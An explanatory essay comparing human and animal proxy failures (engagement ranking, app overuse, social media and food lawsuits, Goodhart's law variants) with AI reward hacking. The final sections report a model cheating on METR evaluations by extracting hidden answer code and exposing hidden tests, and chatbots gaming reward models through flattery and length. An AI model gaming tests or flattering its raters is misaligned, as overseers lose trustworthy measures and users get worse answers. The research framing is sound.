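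An AI companion, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner, might also provide attention and affection, social cues that people evolved to respond to. These cues normally came from someone who could also share food or help in a fight, which the chatbot can't do. The companion app could test which replies keep people talking. But long conversations alone wouldn't show that the app was exploiting its users, because a lonely person might reasonably want them. Researchers would also have to ask whether users would choose that much conversation in advance, and whether it replaced time with other people.

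### Clicks and stated preferences

What people do is often called their revealed preference, and what they report wanting is their stated preference. Milli and colleagues compared the two for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the posts in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

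| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with most recent posts, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the post | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Wanting more posts like it, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting more posts like it, political posts only | −0.18 |

For political posts, engagement conflicted with stated preference, since users got more of what they said they didn't want. Over all posts, however, they slightly preferred Twitter's selection, so the audit doesn't support the claim that engagement ranking generally shows people things they would rather avoid. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

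Milli and colleagues cite a theory that people evolved to pay special attention to information that is prestigious, moral, emotional or about their own group, and that ranking algorithms exploit this tendency. The amplified anger found in the audit fits the theory, but the audit can't show whether the attraction to such posts is inherited.

When the researchers reordered each person's roughly twenty posts by stated preference, the selection contained less anger and hostility. But hostility fell mainly because the new ranking removed attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking posts by what people say they want may therefore reinforce views they already hold.

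### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) looked for a different conflict, between what people do now and what they want their future selves to do. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that their earlier use had been partly habit.

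Other participants could set daily time limits that took effect the next day. Although nobody paid them to do so, 89 per cent set limits, and average use in the group fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. People probably wouldn't pay to restrict their own future choices unless they expected to want something different later.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. These problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

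The estimated cost was $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for 254 million American users. But Allcott and colleagues also cite estimates that single platforms give their American users benefits worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. People can therefore overuse a product that still does them more good than harm.

The experiment supports the idea that sellers' and buyers' aims differ, but it didn't vary the design of any app, so the same participants might also have overused an app that nobody had optimised. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, so a tool hidden in a phone's settings would probably have less effect. The average participant was 34, and none was under 18.

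### The case for sellers

Product research often helps firms make things that people would still want after thinking carefully. A firm can use tasting panels to make a diet drink that people like as much as a sugary one. Some apps, such as One Sec and ScreenZen, are meant to help people control their phone use by adding a short pause before another app opens.

Firms can find products that exploit human nature even though many of their new products fail, because they search by trial and error. If each trial has a 5 per cent chance of finding an improvement, a firm that runs 50 trials has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one. Failures limit the search when each trial requires a factory and an advertising campaign, but they hardly limit a firm that can test a change in software.

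Buyers can also learn from the harm a product does, though probably faster from a hangover than from a disease that develops over thirty years. *Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics* examines how Americans' consumption of cigarettes, sugar and prescription opioids rose so high and later fell. However, *Beyond False Dichotomies in Ultra‐Processed Food Policy* argues that progress on tobacco also required regulation and changes in the environment and in business practices. (One of its contributors has advised law firms on ultra-processed food.)

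Competition favours healthier products when buyers can recognise them and care about the difference. A drink maker can print a lower sugar content on the can, but an app maker can't as easily prove that its users regret less of their time. Social networks are also hard to leave while one's friends are still on them. Allcott and colleagues point out that having few networks may reduce the pressure on each to benefit its users, and that people may stay on a platform they wish didn't exist because they fear exclusion. Such people keep using the platform because others do, whether or not it offers an exaggerated reward.

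The hardest objection to answer is that calling a product exploitative requires a standard for what people really want. If people want whatever they choose, as Becker and Murphy assumed about addicts, nobody can exploit a preference by satisfying it. Allcott and colleagues suggest a usable test, in which a feature is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it but use it anyway, and engaging if they would choose to have it.

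This standard also has problems. People may plan to read more and scroll less because that sounds respectable, then reasonably decide that they need a rest. The same design may also exploit some people and serve others well. About 42 per cent of the participants expressed no wish to change how much they used their phones, while about 40 per cent wanted to reduce their use by more than a fifth.

### The lawsuits over social media

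Young people, school districts and states have filed thousands of lawsuits accusing social media companies of designing addictive products. The companies deny it. In the first case to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Meta appealed in July.

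In August, several days into a trial in California, Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory. It also agreed to change how Facebook and Instagram work for teenagers, including by limiting scrolling to two hours a day. Snap settled two teenagers' claims on 2 November, after the other companies had. Later that month, The Straits Times' *YouTube finalising multibillion-dollar settlement with US schools over social media addiction claims* reported a provisional agreement worth about $3 billion, which most of the school districts still had to accept.

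A settlement doesn't establish whether the accusations were true. It can also benefit a company by keeping executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026).

### The lawsuits over food

Plaintiffs have had less success against food manufacturers. In the first major case, a young man named Martinez, who had developed type 2 diabetes and fatty liver disease by age 16, sued 11 companies over 179 products. A federal judge in Philadelphia dismissed the case in 2025 and refused in mid-2026 to let him amend it. According to Fusaro's *A Final Dismissal in First Ultraprocessed Foods Lawsuit*, the court said the complaint raised "serious concerns" but failed to show that any particular product or company had caused his illnesses. He could still appeal, and similar cases were pending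 in several other states in July 2026.

San Francisco's city attorney sued nine manufacturers of ultra-processed food in December 2025. National Law Review's *Ultra-Processed Food Manufacturers Face New Litigation Challenges in California and Beyond* (2026) explains that the city accuses them of creating a public nuisance, so it may not have to link each product to one person's disease. The case returned to state court in April 2026 and had not been decided by August.

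In *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?*, the obesity researcher Ludwig (2026) disagrees with the complaint's emphasis on hyper-palatable food. He argues that the link between ultra-processed foods and obesity must be explained by how food affects metabolism. If he is right, firms' search for tasty recipes may have succeeded without being the main cause of the harm.

### Intent and blind selection

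San Francisco's complaint, which Ludwig quotes, accuses the companies of acting "with the intent of hacking human biological instincts". John and colleagues point out that words like "hacking" suggest human intent, although a proxy can fail without it.

Market selection can produce an exploitative product without anyone intending it. Suppose ten bakeries change their recipes, some to cut costs and others to make bread last longer. One change happens to make the bread softer, so people eat more of it. That bakery grows and the others copy its recipe, although nobody knows why it sells.

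The best evidence of intent would be a document written before a decision, in which staff recommended a feature because people would struggle to stop using it. Evidence of blind selection would include records showing that a firm measured only sales and that rivals with different plans ended up with similar products. High sales alone are consistent with either explanation.

A firm may also discover that its product causes harm it didn't plan, and carry on. Several states accused Meta partly of this, alleging that it designed its apps to keep minors hooked despite what it knew from its own researchers (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). San Francisco similarly alleges that food companies ignored warnings, including one in 1999 about the cost of diet-related disease (Legal Newsline, *What’s next after the first major UPF lawsuit was tossed*). Such a warning could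 show that a company knew about the harm, but not that it chose recipes because people couldn't stop eating them.

The records of A/B tests could reveal more about what a firm knew. Suppose that a new feature raised viewing time by 5 per cent and the share of users who wanted to watch less from 40 to 50 per cent. A firm that saw both results and launched the feature anyway would have knowingly profited from viewing that people didn't want. If it had measured only viewing time, it might not have known, unless it had avoided asking users whether they wanted to watch less because it expected the answer.

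## Distribution shift, over-optimisation and adversarial exploitation as kinds of Goodhart failure

A video app designed to maximise viewing time and a road where mayflies lay their eggs both involve a proxy that no longer tracks its goal. The app's owner may have tested many features to find the ones that keep people watching, whereas nobody built the road to attract insects. A remedy for one may therefore not work for the other.

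### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the relation between a proxy and a goal can break down. In the table, *P* is the proxy and *V* is the value someone hopes to get by pursuing *P*.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high proxy also means choosing a high error | *P* = *V* + error |
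| Extremal | Extreme values of the proxy occur where the usual relation doesn't hold | *V* = *P* + *x* up to a threshold, and *P* + *y* above it |
| Causal | Someone who relies on the proxy intervenes and breaks its link to the goal | *P* is set directly, with no effect on *V* |
| Adversarial | An agent with different aims breaks the link | the agent's new aim = its old aim + *P* |

A causal failure can occur when a planner uses past wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. It can also occur when a teacher changes pupils' marks, which raises the proxy without adding to their knowledge. Addictive drugs do something similar when they act directly on dopamine signalling.

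Adversarial failures often begin with an incentive. When officials in Hanoi paid for rat tails, they gave residents a new aim alongside their existing ones, which was to increase *P*, the number of tails. Some found that farming rats was the easiest way to do this. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a supposed bounty in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

An adversary can also exploit a proxy when nobody has offered an incentive. Suppose a company hires the applicants with the best test scores, and a score is the sum of ability and exam technique. A recruiter who wants his friends to get jobs can put forward only the friends with good exam technique, and the test will then favour them.

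The boundaries between the four kinds are not sharp. Manheim and Garrabrant say that they often occur together. John and colleagues say that the extremal kind is arguably a general version of the regressional one, and that the adversarial kind seems to be a special case of the causal one.

### Disappointing choices and harmful ones

A regressional failure usually disappoints more than it harms. Suppose that *P* = *V* + *E*, where the value *V* and the error *E* are independent and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On average, half of an option's score then comes from value and half from error, so an option with a *P* of 4 has an expected value of 2. More generally,

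expected *V* = *P* × variance of *V* / (variance of *V* + variance of *E*).

Someone who expected a value of 4 will be disappointed, but 2 is still much better than the average of 0. Fewer than one in 400 options with a *P* of 4 turn out worse than average. A bird that chooses the largest of several real eggs is in a similar position, because the egg is probably large partly for reasons unrelated to hatching. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that no choice of measure can avoid this effect entirely, since every inexact measure contains some error.

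Extremal failures can do real harm, even without any measurement error. Suppose that

*V* = *P* − 0.1*P*².

| *P* | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *V* | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 | −2.4 |

An animal whose ancestors met only values of *P* up to 2 would do well to follow the rule "more is better". The rule works until *P* reaches 5. Beyond that, each increase in the proxy reduces the value, which falls to zero when *P* is 10. Measuring *P* more accurately wouldn't help, because the animal already measures it perfectly.

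In this example, one formula holds across the whole range, but the simple rule fits it only in the familiar part. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. They distinguish it from a change in regime, where a different process takes over. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The 20 cm wooden egg is a change in regime, because no formula for how real eggs hatch applies to wood.

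### Who moved the input

The word "adversarial" identifies who broke the link between proxy and goal, while the other three terms describe how it broke. Manheim and Garrabrant's own adversaries work by creating regressional, extremal or causal failures. It is therefore useful to ask separately who or what moved the input outside the range in which the proxy worked. There are three possible answers:

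- The environment changed for reasons unrelated to the proxy, which is distribution shift.
- The organism's own pursuit of the proxy took it outside the old range, which is over-optimisation.
- Another agent with its own aim searched for inputs that satisfy the proxy, which is adversarial exploitation.

Great tits nesting in sawfly-damaged forest are a nearly pure case of distribution shift. The nest boxes stayed the same while the food supply got worse, and neither the birds nor the sawflies were trying to make nest sites look better.

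John and colleagues explain why chance changes in the environment can be enough to break a proxy. A proxy reflects the limited set of environments in which it evolved or was designed, but possible future environments are unlimited, and the proxy will fail in some of them. Optimisation makes failure more likely because it steers towards the environments where the proxy fails. The rat farms of Hanoi, for example, would not have appeared by chance, since only the bounty made them worth building.

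Suppose an animal could encounter a hundred new foods, and the two sweetest contain no nutrients. If it encounters one of the hundred at random, the chance that the food has no nutrients is 2 per cent. If it tries all of them and keeps returning to the sweetest, it will end up eating one without nutrients. A firm that tests all hundred and sells only the sweetest produces the same result, even if its customers never look for anything sweeter.

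### Classifying the cases

| Case | Who or what moved the input | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Insects laying eggs on asphalt | road builders with no interest in insects | mainly distribution shift |
| Cuckoos | cuckoos, through natural selection | adversarial exploitation |
| Sweetener in a diet drink | the manufacturer and the drinker | deliberate use of a failed proxy |
| Snack food | recent abundance, eaters and manufacturers | all three |
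| Pornography | new technology, viewers and websites | possibly all three |

Aquatic insects' attraction to asphalt is partly a case of over-optimisation, or extremal Goodhart failure. Many of these insects respond most strongly to polarisation above the natural range, so they may choose a road over a river when both are within reach.

A single road can cause different kinds of failure in different species. The infected mantids in Japan walked on asphalt that polarised light slightly less, on average, than permanent water did. The proxy wasn't extreme, but asphalt had become a second cause of it, alongside water. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an ignored additional cause and say that it can make regressional failure worse by adding error to the proxy.

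Cuckoos are the clearest adversaries among these cases, although they don't plan anything and natural selection does the searching.

The manufacturer of a diet drink searched for a substance that activates the sweet taste receptor without supplying energy. This search was not adversarial, because the buyer wants such a drink. It would become adversarial if, for example, the firm used sweeteners to sell people food they would rather not eat.

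Snack food is harder to classify. Cheap fat, sugar and salt are a change in the environment. People also choose the foods they find most rewarding, including ones they cook at home, and firms test recipes to find what sells. An experiment could estimate how much the firms' search contributes to overeating by letting some people cook whatever they like from basic ingredients while others choose from commercial products. If both groups overate equally, the search would seem to add little.

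Pornography could involve the same three processes, since the internet supplies new apparent partners, viewers look for them, and websites can test what attracts clicks. These processes explain how a proxy could fail, but the evidence that pornography displaces sex with a partner is weak, so it isn't clear that one has failed for most viewers.

### Why the kind of failure affects the remedy

When distribution shift causes the failure, a single repair may be enough. A white grid stopped solar panels from attracting aquatic insects, and panels don't adapt to attract them again. Male jewel beetles returned to females after a manufacturer changed its beer bottle. Both repairs restored the difference between the real object and the false one, and the people who made them had no reason to undo them.

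Limiting pursuit of the proxy helps prevent over-optimisation. People who keep certain foods out of the house, for example, still like those foods but have to make more effort to eat them. A better proxy also helps, as the gut signal did for mice choosing between sugar and sweetener.

An adversary can respond to a repair. If a government limited the sugar in snacks, for example, firms might make them softer instead, which can also lead people to eat more. Changing what the adversary gains may be more effective. John and colleagues report that, in economic models of pay, the best incentives are weaker when workers can distort the measure of their performance. By the same reasoning, an app could charge a fixed fee instead of selling advertising.

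Repeated repairs can still succeed. John and colleagues describe how drug companies and their regulators spent much of the twentieth century working around each other's moves, yet medicines became much safer.

Mixed cases may need several remedies. If snack makers stopped testing recipes, for example, the recipes they had already found would remain on sale, and people could still fry chips at home.

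### Is runaway selection a failure?

Some of the commentaries published with John and colleagues' article questioned what should count as a proxy failure. One dispute concerns runaway sexual selection, a process proposed by the biologist Ronald Fisher. If most peahens prefer long tails, a peahen that chooses a short-tailed male will have sons that few females want. The preference can therefore persist even if long tails don't indicate good health.

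Suppose that a long-tailed male's sons have a 50 per cent chance of surviving to breed and each survivor fathers six young, while a short-tailed male's sons have an 80 per cent chance and each survivor fathers two. A female averages 3 grandchildren per son if she chooses the long-tailed male and 1.6 if she chooses the short-tailed one. Tail length has failed as a proxy for survival but still works as a proxy for her fitness, because fitness includes her sons' success in attracting mates.

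The population may still suffer, since more males would survive if nobody preferred long tails. John and colleagues compare this to Princeton University's attempt to stop grade inflation. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and Princeton abandoned the policy.

Critics also dispute a case involving marsupials. In some species, mothers bear more young than they have teats, and the newborns that reach a teat first survive. In one observation, 18 newborn opossums reached a pouch with 13 teats. John and colleagues regard speed as the mother's proxy for quality and argue that newborns exploit it by developing unusually strong forearms, so a weaker infant can beat a healthier one. But speed has direct value, because a newborn that doesn't reach a teat dies. To show that the proxy fails, researchers would need evidence that the mother would leave more descendants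 if slower, healthier young got the teats.

### Signals that inflate but still inform

Everyone's score on a proxy can rise without making the proxy less useful. If three students with marks of 60, 75 and 90 each gain 10 points, an employer can still rank them. But if each gains 30 and marks are capped at 100, the marks become 90, 100 and 100, and the employer can no longer tell the top two apart.

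Animal signals may inflate in a similar way. In early pregnancy, a mother's body once used luteinising hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Primate embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it, and mothers came to require more of the signal. Embryos now produce amounts that John and colleagues call "heroic". They call this kind of arms race a "proxy treadmill", in which agents find ways to produce a signal using fewer resources and regulators respond by demanding more of it or adding new requirements.

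Biologists disagree about how often this makes signals unreliable. A signal may stay informative if healthy animals can sustain more of it than weak ones can, or if it depends so directly on health that animals cannot fake it. In some fish, males seem to get around these limits. Females prefer redder males, whose colour normally comes from carotenoid pigments, but some males make other red pigments that may require fewer resources.

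Harris (2024), in *The determinants of proxy treadmilling in evolutionary models of reliable signals*, argues that this disagreement arises partly because biologists' models make different assumptions about the effects of Goodhart's law. In Harris's view, these assumptions explain why some models predict a treadmill and others predict stable, reliable signals. If so, a model in which signals stay reliable is good evidence against treadmills only if its assumptions fit the species in question.

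### Does failure depend on the observer?

In *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, Pernu (2024) argues that whether a proxy fails depends on how broadly one views the system. For example, a sweetener fails as a guide to energy but succeeds as part of a person's plan to lose weight.

John and colleagues partly agree, since they say a claim of failure always refers to a particular regulator's goal. In a company, the proxy by which managers judge the sales department, such as revenue, may be the department's own goal. Staff who inflate the revenue figures with an accounting trick then meet the department's goal but not the company's.

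This means we have to state the goal, but whether an animal has failed at it is still a matter of fact. Once biologists have chosen fitness as the standard, a gull that deserts three good eggs for a wooden one has done badly by that standard.

For people, George Ainslie suggests a different standard in another of the commentaries. He argues that welfare depends on what people find rewarding and that its link with evolutionary fitness is "purely historic". In his terms, a reward is a hijacker only if the preference for it is temporary. Crisps would be a hijacker for someone who wants them at midnight but wishes at every other time that they wouldn't eat them, but not for someone who steadily prefers them even after considering the consequences. Ainslie's standard is close to Allcott and colleagues' test for an addictive feature.

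### When pursuing a proxy starts to hurt

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied over-optimisation on its own, using small simulated worlds that didn't change and had no adversaries. In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns which actions bring it the most reward. For each world, such as a grid to cross or a set of branching paths to follow, the researchers defined a true reward and several proxies that resembled it to different degrees. They then increased how strongly the program favoured actions that scored well on a proxy.

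In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose to a peak and then fell as the program optimised the proxy further. In the rest, the true reward was highest at the end. The percentage depends on the worlds and proxies the researchers chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often proxies fail elsewhere.

Their explanation is geometric. Each way of behaving in one of these worlds corresponds to a point in a flat-sided solid, and each reward increases fastest in a particular direction. A program that improves its proxy score moves through the solid roughly in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the program reaches a side of the solid, it can improve its proxy score only by moving along that side, which may lower the true reward.

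Suppose the angle between the two rewards is 60 degrees. Each step in the proxy's direction then raises the proxy by 1 and the true reward by 0.5. If the wall runs at 60 degrees to the proxy and 120 degrees to the true reward, each step along it still raises the proxy by 0.5 but lowers the true reward by 0.5.

Karwowski and colleagues proved that a program can use this slowdown to avoid the fall. It can stop when the gain per step drops below a threshold, provided that it knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and true rewards. In the example, the threshold is the sine of 60 degrees, or about 0.87, so the program stops at the wall. This rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the world. The rule is cautious because it stops the program as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle might start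 to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth considers a more general form of the same problem, in which a proxy leaves out some of the things that matter. He builds on a 2020 result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who showed that when resources are limited, maximising such a proxy eventually pushes everything it omits to the lowest possible level.

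In one of Neth's examples, true value is happiness *x* plus beauty *y*, but the proxy measures only happiness. Neither quantity can be negative, and limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* at or below 20. From a start of *x* = 3 and *y* = 3, *x* can rise to about 3.6 before resources run out, which raises true value from 6 to about 6.6. After that, more happiness requires less beauty. When happiness reaches its maximum of about 4.25, beauty is 0, so true value has fallen to about 4.25. But from a start of *x* = 2 and *y* = 2, maximising happiness would raise true value slightly, from 4 to about 4.25.

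Neth therefore looks for conditions under which pursuing a proxy makes things worse than they were at the start. He shows that this eventually happens if the proxy omits something that is currently above its minimum, and every achievable outcome with that thing at its minimum is worse than the present. For a firm that measures only how much people like a snack, the omitted thing might be the snack's fibre content. The result doesn't predict how soon the harm begins.

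Neth also considers a simpler version of early stopping, in which one pursues a proxy until things start to get worse, then looks for a better one. This requires knowing only whether true value is rising or falling, not the angle between the proxy and the true goal. A gull sitting on a wooden egg can't tell which is happening, and a person may learn too late that a diet has done harm.

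## Where the comparison with specification gaming holds and where it fails

The engineers who train an AI system can be as badly placed as the gull, because the system's score may keep rising after its real performance has begun to fall. Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, occurs when an AI system scores well on the objective its designers gave it in a way they did not intend. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a program in a boat-racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

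Gaming can also make a measurement unreliable. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. It also submitted unfinished work containing code that would reveal a task's hidden tests. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating.

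| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. It adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change any of its conclusions.

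### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues give a formal definition. A policy is a rule for what a program does in each situation. Let *P*(*π*) be the proxy reward that a policy *π* earns on average, and *T*(*π*) the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies *π* and *π*′ for which

*P*(*π*′) > *P*(*π*) and *T*(*π*′) < *T*(*π*).

Switching from *π* to *π*′ would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward, but the definition doesn't require the program to ever switch.

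In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. This makes the proxy and the true reward a hackable pair. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. The robot can then raise its score only by cleaning at least one more counted room, which makes up for the owner's loss if the kitchen is left dirty.

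This protection disappears if the robot can clean a room only on some days. A robot that cleans only the attic every day averages 1 on the proxy and 1 for the owner. A robot that cleans the attic on nine days out of ten and the kitchen every day averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 for the owner, so the worse robot scores higher on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a program can randomise freely, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant.

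By that standard, almost every evolved reward is hackable, so showing that a cue could mislead an animal adds little. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to actual harm. It starts from a reference policy, such as the way people typically drive, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. A program is reward hacking if it pursues the proxy and gets less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse's. The hypothetical gull A still meets it if the reference is a gull that stays on its own three eggs, because gull A has 2.1 fewer expected chicks.

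### Two ways to draw the comparison

To compare an animal with an AI system, one has to decide which process corresponds to training.

In the first mapping, natural selection is the designer, fitness is the intended goal and evolved reward is the specification. A child who fills up on sweets has met the specification without reaching the goal. In the second mapping, training happens within one lifetime. Evolved reward strengthens whatever behaviour produces it, as a reward function does when a program is trained, and the behaviour becomes a habit.

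| | Selection as designer | Evolved reward as trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | many generations | one life |
| Product | an inherited liking for sweetness | a habit of buying one brand of biscuit |
| Clearest case | a gull on a wooden egg | a mouse that learns to prefer MDG, which has no usable energy |

The second mapping has some support among people who study both brains and AI. In an answer to *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, Steven Byrnes says it is basically correct that evolution mostly designs an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. This account fits rats that press levers and people who check their phones, but it fits the gull less well, because the gull's response to a large egg seems to be largely inherited.

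### What carries over

In both mappings, behaviour depends on an imperfect proxy, something pushes that proxy towards high values, and the failure occurs in conditions where the proxy had never been tested.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence in chatbots. Developers often train a scoring model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to score well on it. At first, higher scores go with better answers. Stronger training then pushes the chatbot towards answers unlike those the scoring model was trained on, just as an oversized egg is unlike the 4 to 6 cm eggs that a gull's ancestors saw. Superficial features such as length, an authoritative tone or flattery come to dominate the score.

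Some of these features resemble supernormal stimuli. Length, for example, normally goes with thoroughness. If the scoring model scores a padded answer above a shorter and better one, it is responding to an exaggerated version of a natural cue, and the user gets a worse answer.

Developers can address this by collecting more examples, including strange ones, whereas selection can act only on situations that animals actually meet. Karwowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which a language model's true performance rose and then fell as the model was optimised against a scoring model. The effect was weaker when the scoring model was larger and had been trained on more data.

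### Selection has no intentions

METR could say which solutions broke the rules because people had written the tasks with a purpose. Nobody wrote a task for the gull, so one might object that nothing has gone wrong in its case, since natural selection has no purpose that the gull's behavior could defeat.

The formal definitions survive this objection. Skalse's needs two rankings of policies, and it doesn't matter whether anyone intended either of them.

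Evolution's lack of a designer matters more when a flawed proxy has to be corrected. An engineer who sees the boat going in circles can change the scoring the same day, whereas natural selection takes generations to change a response.

A related objection is that fitness was never the organism's own goal, so a person who eats sweets isn't acting against a goal of their own. That is true, but it doesn't distinguish people from AI systems, because racing was the designers' goal and not the boat program's. The objection does rule out the idea that people have a duty to maximise fitness, or that someone who uses contraception has malfunctioned.

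Writers on AI also dispute whether people have failed by the standard of fitness. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* claims that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's measure. The size of the human population supports this claim, but, as in the earlier example of a richer environment, it is little guide to what selection now favours within that population.

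Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that selection favoured particular traits, such as a liking for sweetness, and that most people still have them. Sotala therefore claims, in the essay's alternative title, that evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalisation. This is a fair point about traits, but a designer usually cares about results. A taste for sugar is robust if it persists unchanged in a world full of sweets, but it causes trouble there because it persists.

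### Failure during training and failure afterwards

The boat program earned points for going in circles while it was still learning. A liking for sweetness, by contrast, improved fitness while sweet foods were mostly fruit and honey, and became a problem after the food supply changed. In this respect mismatch is closer to goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system trained on a correct objective competently pursues a different goal in new situations.

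*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a program that was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin, which correctly specified what its designers wanted. During training, reaching the coin usually meant reaching the end of the level. The program learned to go to the end, and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training it could follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a guide that always took a wrong order. The program followed the new guide skilfully past obstacles and kept collecting negative reward, even though it could observe that reward.

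Shah and colleagues distinguish this from a loss of ability. When they turned the program's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and pursued no goal. A gull on a wooden egg resembles the program with the wrong guide, because it still incubates well. Their definition doesn't require the program to represent a goal or want anything, so it can apply to a gull without implying that the gull has plans.

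In another of their experiments, a program earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster. Shields earned no points, but they protected the program from monsters. One version trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, trained programs often destroyed all the monsters, but this version kept collecting shields afterward and so gathered fewer apples. It stored protection against a danger that had passed, much as Neel's thrifty genotype would. A version trained in episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, did almost as well as one trained in episodes of 200.

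The difference in timing holds for the first mapping but mostly disappears in the second. A mouse that learns to prefer MDG gets a false signal of sugar every time it drinks, so the proxy fails while the mouse is learning. Even gaming and misgeneralisation can be hard to tell apart. Shah and colleagues rewarded a program for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. As the program became better at chopping, it changed its environment by clearing most of its forests, and then earned almost nothing for a long time before learning to leave some trees.

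METR's case is also hard to classify. The cheating happened in a test, after training, so the model may have been repeating something that had earned reward in training or applying a more general habit to new tasks, and METR's figures don't show which.

Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the terms synonymous with reward hacking or closely related to it. The two are still worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. The boat program needed a better score, whereas the shield collector already had a correct score and needed more varied experience.

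### Who does the searching

An AI system that games its objective finds the loophole itself, with help from the training process, but much exploitation of evolved rewards depends on a third party, such as a snack maker or a cuckoo. Neither mapping has an obvious place for this third party.

The comparison fits better if the animal is the judge that makes the mistake, rather than the product of training, as in both earlier mappings. In John and colleagues' terms, the gull is the regulator and the eggs are the agents, so the gull corresponds to the scoring model and the wooden egg to an answer submitted for scoring. Cuckoo eggs that fool a warbler lead to more cuckoos, just as answers that fool a scoring model become more common in the chatbot's output.

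This reversed comparison also covers the arms race between cuckoo and host, and a chatbot trained on users' ratings, where the judge is a person with evolved social rewards. An answer to *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* counts such arms races among the useful parallels, because attackers usually beat defenders in contests over inputs designed to fool AI systems. According to Wang and colleagues, chatbots and the models that score them also adapt to each other, but they often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

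The parallel is still limited because a developer controls both the chatbot and its judge and can stop training either, whereas nobody can change the separate interests of a warbler and a cuckoo.

### Fullness, learning and second thoughts

A typical reinforcement learning program maximises one number, and a higher number is always better. People have several rewards, many of which fade as they are satisfied. People also learn from consequences and can reject an urge on reflection. For example, when Allcott and colleagues let participants set daily limits, most did.

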